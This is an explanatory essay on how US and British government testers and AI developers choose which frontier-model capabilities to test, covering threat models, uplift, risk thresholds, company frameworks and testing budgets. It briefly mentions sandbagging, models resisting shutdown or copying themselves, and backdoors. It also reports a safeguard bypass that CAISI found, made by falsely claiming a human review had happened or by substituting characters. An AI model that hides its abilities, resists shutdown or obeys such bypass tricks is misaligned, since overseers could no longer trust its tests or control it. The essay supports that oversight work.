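# How governments choose which AI capabilities to test for national security

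## What do governments test for when they test an AI model for national security?

Governments test new AI models for national security by examining them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. This testing began in 2023 and covers *frontier models*, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Testers mostly check whether a model can break into computer systems or help a person make a biological or chemical weapon. In the United States, the main testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both offices provide information about what a model can do, ideally before its public release, but neither can forbid a company to release it.

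CAISI's official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most documents on the office's work use the older name.

The basic test is the *capability evaluation*, which measures what a model can do, or can help a person do, rather than how it usually behaves. Testers might give a model a program with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it. A model that refuses every request for malicious code may still be able to write it, and a test of ordinary behaviour would miss that. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International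 Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts a capability as dangerous only when it weakens some obstacle on a believable path to harm.

### One test from start to finish

A *coverage trigger* is the rule that determines which models get tested. A law might cover every model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. CAISI's trigger is looser and is met when a company that has signed an agreement gives the office access to an upcoming model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these versions matters because safeguards can fail, and anyone who gets past them can use the model's underlying abilities.

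The testers then choose which harms to test for. *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, explains how CAISI's predecessor, where Knight was a senior policy adviser, made this choice. The office defined risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its impact. Bad advice from a chatbot to one person is likely but usually does little harm, while help with a chemical weapon is unlikely but could be disastrous. The office concentrated on national security and public safety, which in practice meant chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and using AI models to develop other AI models in harmful ways.

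For each chosen harm, the testers need a *threat model*, which is a step-by-step account of who could cause it, how, and what the AI would contribute. For example, a criminal gang with one competent programmer wants to hold a hospital's network to ransom but can't find a way in until the model provides one. CSIS compares the money, skill, materials and access an actor already has to a ladder, and the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor to a gate. AI adds rungs to the ladder. It can explain uranium enrichment to anyone but supplies no centrifuges, so the same answer would help a lone amateur very little but may help a state with a civilian nuclear industry a good deal. When CAISI expanded its testing in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, as saying that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them."

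The next step is *elicitation*, which means getting the model to show its full ability. CSIS warns that results vary a great deal with the prompts, the tools the model can use, the time it has and the tester's skill. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or inadequate testing, and it is hard to tell which from the score alone. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Knight points out that if the answers to a test leak into a model's training data, the model can score perfectly and then do poorly on a fresh test with very similar questions.

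The tests range from automated question sets to long practical exercises. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes cyber specialists who measure how well models find software vulnerabilities, write exploits and automate the routine parts of an attack, and a chemistry and biology team that assesses abilities such as predicting and designing biological molecules. Evaluators also use red-teaming, in which people or other AI models play the adversary. Knight distinguishes a broad search for any weakness from a later, targeted attack on the weaknesses it found.

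Some studies also measure *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In one study that CSIS cites, the odds that a nonexpert would write a workable protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with the internet alone. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed several stages of the physical work. Both results can be true, since the first study measured how well people wrote a protocol and the second measured whether they could do the laboratory work.

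Somebody then has to decide whether the result is bad enough to act on. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said it will change what it does. A company might promise to restrict access to any model that can take over a well-defended corporate network without human help. A *risk threshold* is a stated level of expected harm that is judged too high to accept, such as a yearly chance of more than one in ten thousand that a model leads to an attack killing a thousand people. (Both examples are invented.) A test can show fairly directly that a model has crossed a capability threshold. To apply a risk threshold, an analyst must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would fail even with the model's help, and how well the defences would hold. When CAISI announced its new agreements in May 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported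 that it was unclear what standards the office would apply.

Finally, the testers report to the developer and to the government. CAISI writes reports, briefings and memos for officials. Developers can get quite specific findings. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that in CAISI's work with Anthropic, testers found they could bypass the model's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human review had taken place or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. This was a test of safeguards rather than capabilities, but the two are often tested alongside each other.

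### How the testing offices came about

Both offices began in 2023 as AI *safety* institutes. Britain's came first, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the US government announced its own shortly afterwards. Knight argues for a government body partly because independent researchers often can't afford the computing power for thorough tests. In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

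President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) divided the testing among agencies in October 2024. It made the Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute, the main contact for developers and the lead on voluntary, unclassified tests. These covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of AI systems to act on their own. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, and it was to share its findings with the president's national security adviser, other agencies and the developers. The memorandum assigned classified testing of offensive cyber abilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of classified networks.

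The Energy Department handled testing for nuclear and radiological risks. It manages the US nuclear stockpile through its National Nuclear Security Administration and can run tests that use classified weapons data. It had to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, testing it as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training that might strengthen the relevant abilities). Biden asked only for a roadmap and a pilot project for classified chemical and biological testing.

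The institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 to connect these agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. Members lend experts and facilities, develop tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

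The British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" after the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American one as CAISI, and people still dispute what the change means. According to the mission list that SSTI reproduced from the Commerce announcement, CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks". NIST's current page keeps that wording and gives hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples leave out autonomous behaviour, which Biden had named, as well as privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, which his memorandum had allowed testers to cover where appropriate. The list also adds foreign AI systems, including the possibility of hidden backdoors in them.

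It is less clear how much the daily work changed. Knight, speaking after the British renaming and before the American one, had seen no shift in what the institutes worked on. UK AISI has kept testing in the familiar areas. CSIS cites UK AISI's 2025 finding that frontier models beat expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests, and its 2026 measurements of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. CAISI's testing extends somewhat beyond weapons and hacking. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) shows four kinds of evaluation: tests of general abilities such as mathematics and software engineering, national-security tests, quick assessments of Chinese models, and tests of how well AI agents resist attack.

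On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. SecureWorld described the five as every major US frontier lab, which slightly overstates the coverage because Meta was not among them.

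On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls the old memorandum outdated and a burden on the government's adoption of AI. NSPM-11 is mainly about that adoption. It calls for standard testing methods from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, but its public text does not divide pre-release testing among Commerce, the NSA and Energy, as the old memorandum did. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may cover some of this. The Energy Department remains on CAISI's list of partner agencies, but the published order that put it in charge of nuclear tests and gave it a deadline is no longer in force.

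### What the testers can require

Government testing bodies mostly have little authority over AI developers. US testing by agreement is voluntary, so CAISI depends on companies choosing to take part, and SecureWorld notes that the office has no permanent legal standing. The TRAINS Taskforce coordinates agencies but has no authority over developers. Knight describes UK AISI as a research body with no regulatory role.

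Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified cyber benchmark. According to Breaking Defense (2026), developers cannot opt out of that assessment and can only decline to provide access. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

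That leaves the decision to release with the developers, who also run their own tests. They usually do so under a *safety framework*, a published policy on which capabilities the company tracks and what it does when they appear. In September 2026 the heads of the largest US AI companies signed a "morally binding" pact that includes outside audits of their controls. TechSpot found no penalty for breaking it, and companies can apparently pick their own evaluators. The government also has options beyond voluntary testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies presumably consider this when deciding whether to cooperate with the testers.

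### Too many harms for the testers available

A government could test for many harms. The TRAINS Taskforce began with nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, and its announcement left the list open. Biden's earlier memorandum also included models that automate the development of other dangerous models, and asked for guidance on harassment and impersonation. SecureWorld's commentators worry about AI agents that run building systems and industrial machinery, a risk that tests of software skills alone may not capture.

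CAISI's resources are much more limited. On 30 September 2026 its careers page listed six teams, none of which was hiring. Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the "tiny" office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

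Testers also have little time. Executive Order 14409 provides for the government to have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service warns that this may not be long enough to identify the risks, and that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. In that time, testers have to set up the model, work out how to draw out its abilities, run the tests and interpret the results. A good hacking test reveals almost nothing about a model's abilities in virology, so each further risk area needs its own threat model and specialists.

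## What makes a risk unique and acute enough to be tested first?

CAISI's mission is to look for "demonstrable risks", a phrase that rules out very little. Developers and lawmakers have published more detailed criteria. The most explicit are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety framework that the company adopted in April of that year. OpenAI puts a capability in its most closely watched group, the Tracked Categories, only if the risk meets five conditions:

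- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: evaluators can build or borrow tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could already bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost or with the same kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
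- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI placed several others in its Research Categories, for which it works on threat models and tests but has not yet set thresholds. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

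OpenAI credits Meta with part of its list. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had four conditions, worded almost identically to OpenAI's: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic outcomes it had described. OpenAI added an important fifth condition, "measurable".

The 2025 criteria may not last much longer. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might meet the framework's highest cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite of the whole document. In September OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing threshold, and late that month OpenAI's *Towards safety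 cases for frontier AI training* promised a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The changes OpenAI described in August affect how it monitors, trains and contains its models but do not alter the five criteria.

### How much harm is severe?

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe risk. One is in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach. The other is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. This newer document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. Its threshold for property damage is at least 200 times lower than the Preparedness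 Framework's, so a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would meet the legal definition but fall far short of the other. OpenAI defends the higher threshold as a way to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms through other safety measures.

The lower figures come from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but an incident qualifies only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. Because of the oversight condition, an attack on a hospital network is covered if the model acts by itself, but apparently not if a gang directs it step by step, even if the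 damage is identical.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect from July, uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning. It gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, but no general casualty figure. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic more specifically has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. The policy sets thresholds for four things: help with known biological or chemical weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and the automation of research. It has no separate threshold for hacking, which is one of OpenAI's three tracked areas.

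In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first looks for the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for "significant" risks that appear earlier. So far these apply to weapons of mass destruction and to AI research and misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

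The European rules define severity without counting deaths or financial losses. The EU's AI Act is concerned with *systemic risks*, which are risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely and have a significant impact on the European market through their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories look for systemic risks of their own model and must always assess four: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A campaign that wrecked an election without killing anyone could qualify as a systemic risk under the European rules, but OpenAI's tracked-category definition would first require an estimate of the damage in money.

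### New compared with what?

A *unique risk* is one that the AI model adds beyond what search engines, older models and other tools already allow. It is also called "net new risk" or "marginal risk". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out an influential version of the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which deals with models that anyone can download. They objected that many warnings about such models described what the model could do but didn't compare that with what people could do without it.

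The test for marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the attacker, estimates how large the risk is without the model, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then gathers evidence of what the model adds, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Existing defences are easy to overlook, but if spam filters and browser warnings already stop most fraudulent emails, a model that writes more convincing ones may change little. When the test was applied to published research on several kinds of misuse, most of the evidence was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk. People sometimes cite this finding as evidence that the risk is small, which it doesn't show.

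Developers use different baselines for this comparison. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the current chatbots. For AI research, its baseline is its own researchers in 2024. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it considers the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. Google reasons that if those models are about as capable and have poor safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

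Comparing each new model only with those already on the market can hide a large cumulative change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of novices could complete a dangerous task with 2021 tools, and that each new model raises the success rate by a fifth over the previous one. The first release takes the rate from 2% to 2.4%. After eight releases it is 8.6%, more than four times the starting rate, although no single release looked alarming.

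Such small steps are very hard to detect. A trial would need about 21,000 people in each group to tell 2.4% from 2% with the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), and around 200 in each group to tell 8.6% from 2%. The laboratory trial of AI help with virology that CSIS cites had 153 participants in total. A tester who compares each model only with its predecessor will probably find "no significant uplift" each time, even as the total uplift grows.

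A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but the conditions of 2021 get harder to recreate every year, because search engines now show AI answers and few volunteers have never used a chatbot. A comparison with 2021 also doesn't show what would happen if one company held back one model. If five equally capable models are already public, holding back a sixth may achieve almost nothing, however far all of them are above the 2021 level. A government needs the fixed baseline to judge how dangerous the general situation has become and whether to strengthen its defences, and the moving one to decide about a particular release.

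The moving baseline becomes a problem when a developer uses it to relax its own safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its framework, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its safeguards does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with these conditions, several developers could each correctly conclude that they add little to what the others have released, yet together lower everyone's protection. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. Its current policy separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

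### Sudden harm and slow harm

An *acute risk* is a risk of severe harm that is sudden or irreversible. The word has a slightly different meaning in the British government's National Risk Register, where acute risks are distinct events that may need an emergency response, such as a terrorist attack, and chronic risks are long-running problems that gradually weaken the economy, communities or national security. The 2023 edition classed AI as a whole as a chronic risk and listed misinformation among its dangers. UK AISI spends much of its effort on weapons and hacking, which could produce acute emergencies. The two approaches are consistent because a technology can be a chronic concern and still make particular acute events more likely.

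The case for testing acute risks first is that they are harder to deal with after release. If a harm builds up slowly, officials can watch for it after release and the developer can change the model. This works much less well if the first clear sign of harm is an epidemic. It also works less well when developers publish the model itself for download, because nobody can recall the copies.

A harm meets OpenAI's condition if it is either instantaneous or has no feasible remedy. An engineered virus might spread unnoticed for weeks, but it would still qualify because nobody could take it back. Some slow harms should qualify for the same reason. If years of AI-generated propaganda left a population unable to agree on who had won an election, it would be hard to find a feasible remedy. Analysts tend to equate slow harms with reversible ones, but OpenAI's wording doesn't support this.

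SB 53 is stricter on this point because it covers only damage from a single incident. A model that helped to kill 60 people in one attack would count, but one that contributed to 60 separate deaths over a year would not. The EU code is looser because it does not require harm to be fast or hard to reverse. Both features count towards treating a risk as systemic, as do others such as wide reach and the ability to set off further harms.

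### Five risks against the five criteria

The table below applies OpenAI's wording to five possible harms. Only the last column gives OpenAI's own decision.

| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI's decision in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes: advice and troubleshooting for a novice | Partly: knowledge tests are quick, laboratory trials slow | Yes: possibly millions of deaths | Yes, if the novice would have failed with 2021 tools | Yes: nobody can recall a spreading pathogen | Tracked |
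| Large cyberattack | Yes | Mostly: an exploit works or it doesn't | Depends on the target | Yes for scale and cost, though hacking is old | Usually immediate, often repairable | Tracked |
| Loss of control | Yes, but people dispute the later steps | Weakly: a model may hide its abilities in a test | Yes, in the worst cases | Yes: no tool of 2021 could do this | Yes, if operators cannot shut the system down | Split: self-improvement tracked, other parts under research |
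| Mass persuasion | Yes for influence campaigns, less clear for near-irresistible persuasion | Partly: experiments can measure changed attitudes | Hard to express in deaths or dollars | Yes for scale and cost, though propaganda is old | Usually slow, with elections a possible exception | Dropped |
| Fraud | Yes | Partly: testers can stage scams, but total losses are hard to predict | Only if many small losses count together | Yes for scale and cost, though fraud is old | Immediate for victims, partly recoverable | Not tracked |

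Help with biological weapons comes closest to meeting all the criteria, which probably explains why it appears in every framework described here. Loss of control is the most novel risk but also the hardest to measure. OpenAI lists *sandbagging*, where a model performs differently in a test than in real use, as a research problem of its own. Even the newer Frontier Governance Framework calls its loss-of-control levels exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

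Whether a risk meets the criteria depends heavily on how the analyst describes the harm. A "cyberattack" fails the severity criterion if it means ransomware at one company, but passes if it means a long failure of the power grid in winter. "Persuasion" could likewise mean slightly better campaign advertisements, or a system that talks engineers at a power company into handing over their passwords. Whoever writes the threat model therefore does much of the selecting, and two careful people can apply the same five criteria and produce different lists.

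The inclusion of self-improvement shows how flexible the list can be. OpenAI tracks it because rapid acceleration in AI capabilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". That reason fits awkwardly with the condition that a risk have an identifiable causal path to a severe harm, though it may well justify watching self-improvement closely. Other risks have not had the same leeway.

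### Should persuasion be on the list?

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The 2025 version dropped persuasion and did not include it even as a Research Category. OpenAI said the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on labelling the origin of digital content and its ban on using its products to manipulate political views. Fortune reported that OpenAI would also restrict use in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor released models for violations.

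In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's argument that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm "entirely unpersuasive." He noted that OpenAI's o3 model had recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category, though a model's opinion of its maker's policy is weak evidence. A stronger objection comes from OpenAI's first framework, which rated persuasion as critical when a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interests. Such a model could recruit insiders at a laboratory or a bank, perhaps within days, and that risk would be severe and net new by any reasonable reading. OpenAI could have argued that such a model is implausible or too far off to test for, but the argument it made only addresses a milder version of the risk.

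Google DeepMind took the opposite course five months later, in September 2025, when it added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company was concerned about models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The company also said it had built new evaluations that include human participants.

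Google DeepMind (2026) later described how such a study works. The researchers record participants' attitudes on a topic, then randomly assign the participants to three groups. One group gets material without any AI, one talks to a model that the researchers have explicitly steered towards manipulation, and one talks to a model without that steering. Afterwards the researchers measure attitudes again and test whether participants will also act differently. The design separates how well manipulation works (efficacy) from how likely a model is to attempt it (propensity).

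So persuasion is measurable in one sense, but it is less clear whether it meets OpenAI's condition that tests *closely track* the potential for severe harm. A shift in attitude during an experiment may fade within a week, and the experiment lacks the rival messages, influence of friends and indifference that a real campaign faces. Google DeepMind still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory.

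Legal frameworks have since led OpenAI to take up harmful manipulation again. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control because the EU code names it. The framework sets capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of deciding how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing before it.

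The companies disagree less than their lists suggest. Both now name the risk and neither treats its measurements as settled, but they differ over whether an uncertain test is worth running before release. OpenAI's position seems reasonable for ordinary influence campaigns, since the harm depends on who uses the model and how far the content spreads, and a laboratory can't observe either. That position is much weaker for extreme one-to-one persuasion, because monitoring might not catch the problem until an insider had already handed something over. A government testing office could reasonably leave influence campaigns to other agencies and still run a modest test for extreme persuasion.

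### When the criteria exclude too much

Requiring a risk to be "measurable" is practical, because a threshold can't be enforced if no test can detect when it is crossed. A testing office that adopts such a threshold will spend its time arguing about definitions. But the requirement favors risks that already have good tests, and those tend to get developed where there is money and attention. Cybersecurity had hacking competitions and lists of known software flaws long before AI became a concern, while loss of control had nothing comparable. If funding goes mainly to the tracked risks, the untracked ones stay hard to measure and so remain untracked. OpenAI's Research Categories partly address this, because the company commits to developing tests for them, but it made no such commitment for persuasion.

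Which risks to test first also depends on who is doing the testing. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of its tracked group partly because a company cannot fully study their development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. The US Energy Department has the classified data and specialists that OpenAI lacks. A government may therefore be able to measure risks that a company cannot, and an agency that copied a developer's list would limit itself to what the developer can measure. It makes more sense for public testers to give extra weight to the risks that only they can test.

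Critics worry that the "net new" condition excludes old harms that AI makes far cheaper, such as fraud. A criminal who once needed a room full of fluent callers might now need one computer. But OpenAI's wording allows for such harms, because an outcome can be new in its scale, its cost or the kind of person who can achieve it. By the same reasoning, one basis for OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity is that a model might automate existing attacks and greatly increase their volume. Applied consistently, the condition would also cover cheap mass fraud and propaganda.

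The severity bar and the preference for sudden harm are therefore the main reasons fraud is not on the list. OpenAI does test how its models respond to criminal requests, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than an earlier model did. But these tests measure how the model behaves rather than what it is capable of.

SB 53 has its own version of the novelty condition, under which a developer need not count the risk from information a model provides if the same information is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is sensible for a single fact, such as the boiling point of a solvent. It works less well for a model that gathers two hundred public facts, puts them in the right order and notices which step the user got wrong. Although each fact may have been public for decades, the public did not have access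 to a patient expert who could put them together.

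## Does testing more risks weaken the tests that matter most?

People who defend a short list of risks mostly argue that specialists and time are scarce. A specialist who spends a week testing for fraud can't spend that week on biological weapons. An office that tries to cover every harm may test for none of them well enough to find the abilities that could kill thousands of people. A simple calculation supports this argument under some conditions, but nobody appears to have measured how much covering more risks weakens the other tests.

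### Dean Ball's case against the old definition

The policy writer Dean Ball made the political version of the argument in two essays for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional: *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, written after the November 2024 election, and *On the US AI Safety Institute*, from early 2025. Ball thought the Biden administration's definition of AI safety was "hopelessly broad" because it ranged from biased algorithms and misinformation to human extinction. He argued that the resulting agenda was too large for officials to carry out. The agenda also included some of the most partisan subjects in American politics, which he said turned many Republicans against all of it, including the parts they might have supported.

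Ball's main example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. One passage recommends that developers and business users consult trade associations, environmental groups, end users and many others about trade-offs involving civil liberties, equity, the planet and the economy. Following this advice would require many consultations and still not tell a company which risk to test first. Ball tolerated the framework as voluntary guidance but objected more strongly when state legislators began citing it, in some cases as a minimum standard for compliance.

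By late 2024, some Republicans wanted to disband the US AI Safety Institute. A few months later, the institute nearly lost almost all its staff after the White House suggested in a memo that agencies consider firing employees still on probation. The memo applied to the whole government, so the near miss is weak evidence about the politics of AI safety. Ball used the occasion to argue that the government should keep the institute and give it more money. He thought measuring the risk of biological attacks and large cyberattacks was obviously a job for government.

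Ball also conceded that, as far as he knew, the institute had not published a single document with a progressive social agenda and most of its staff worried about catastrophes rather than bias. Its test reports fit that description. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) lists what the institute examined in its first two published evaluations. The institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards, and tested OpenAI's o1 in the same areas except safeguards. The breadth Ball complained about was in policy documents, while the testing was already narrow. His essays therefore give a reason to think that a broad definition can endanger an office politically, but no example of one that weakened its tests.

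Even the political evidence for a narrower mission is mixed. In mid-2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* noted that members of both parties had introduced bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis. But Brookings records that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had already tried to do this in 2024, under the office's old name and definition. The narrower mission did not keep the office out of politics either. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments.

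### What a testing office can afford

CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, $10 million comes from Congress and the rest from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The institute puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought no computing power and hired no contractors.

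Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The funding ratios differ mainly because ABC News counts only the $10 million CAISI gets from Congress. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute.

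The amount of testing is harder to compare because one system can go through several evaluations. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, while a Longterm Wiki summary of UK AISI's 2025 review says that UK AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years.

Estimates of what CAISI needs differ mainly because their authors want it to do different things:

| Annual amount | What it would pay for |
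|---|---|
| About $15 million | CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year |
| $20 million | The ceiling that House rules put on a CAISI bill in mid-2026, according to Transformer |
| $26 million | A "limited" CAISI, as estimated by the Institute for Progress |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for 2027 |
| $84 million | A CAISI able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan, also from the Institute for Progress |
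| $100 million | CAISI under a draft of the Great American AI Act |
| $67–155 million | An enlarged "CAISI+" proposed by the Federation of American Scientists, with a further $155–275 million to set it up |

The "limited" CAISI would still run its core tests for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, Chinese propaganda and hidden backdoors. It would save money by, for example, working less with intelligence agencies and leaving AI out of industry's incident-response standards. This version therefore keeps most of the risk list but cuts the work that turns findings into action. That could be a poor trade, since finding a danger doesn't help if nobody outside CAISI learns of it.

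More money would not remove every limit. Some tests need nuclear specialists with security clearances, whom ordinary AI engineers cannot replace, and secure computers that can hold weapons data. The Federation of American Scientists wants a facility cut off from outside networks and strong enough to resist attack by a hostile state. It warns that without one, CAISI could not safely host the internal parameters of frontier models, which some evaluations require. Such a facility takes years to build, so governments have to decide early which risks deserve one.

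The 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 also don't get longer when officials add a risk to the list. Human trials are especially hard to add because each one needs many volunteers, supervision and often laboratory space. An office might manage a few a year, but not one for every risk and every new model.

Defenders of a short list also worry that a minister or national security adviser who gets forty findings of "moderate concern" may miss the two that need a decision that week. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Institute for Progress describes the opposite problem in Washington, where briefings on frontier AI are infrequent and lack detail. And when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, Transformer found that CAISI's tests had little influence on the outcome because nobody had to listen to the office, a problem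 that a shorter report would not have fixed.

### Twelve weeks of testing: a toy model

A toy model makes the scarcity argument more precise. All its numbers are invented. Suppose an office has twelve person-weeks to test a new model and divides them equally among *n* risk areas. If the model has a dangerous ability in some area, the chance that the testers find it after *b* weeks of work there is

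1 − exp(−*b*/4).

Under the formula, each extra week of testing adds less to the chance of finding the ability. Four weeks of work give a 63% chance of finding it, and if the testers miss it, another four weeks give another 63% chance.

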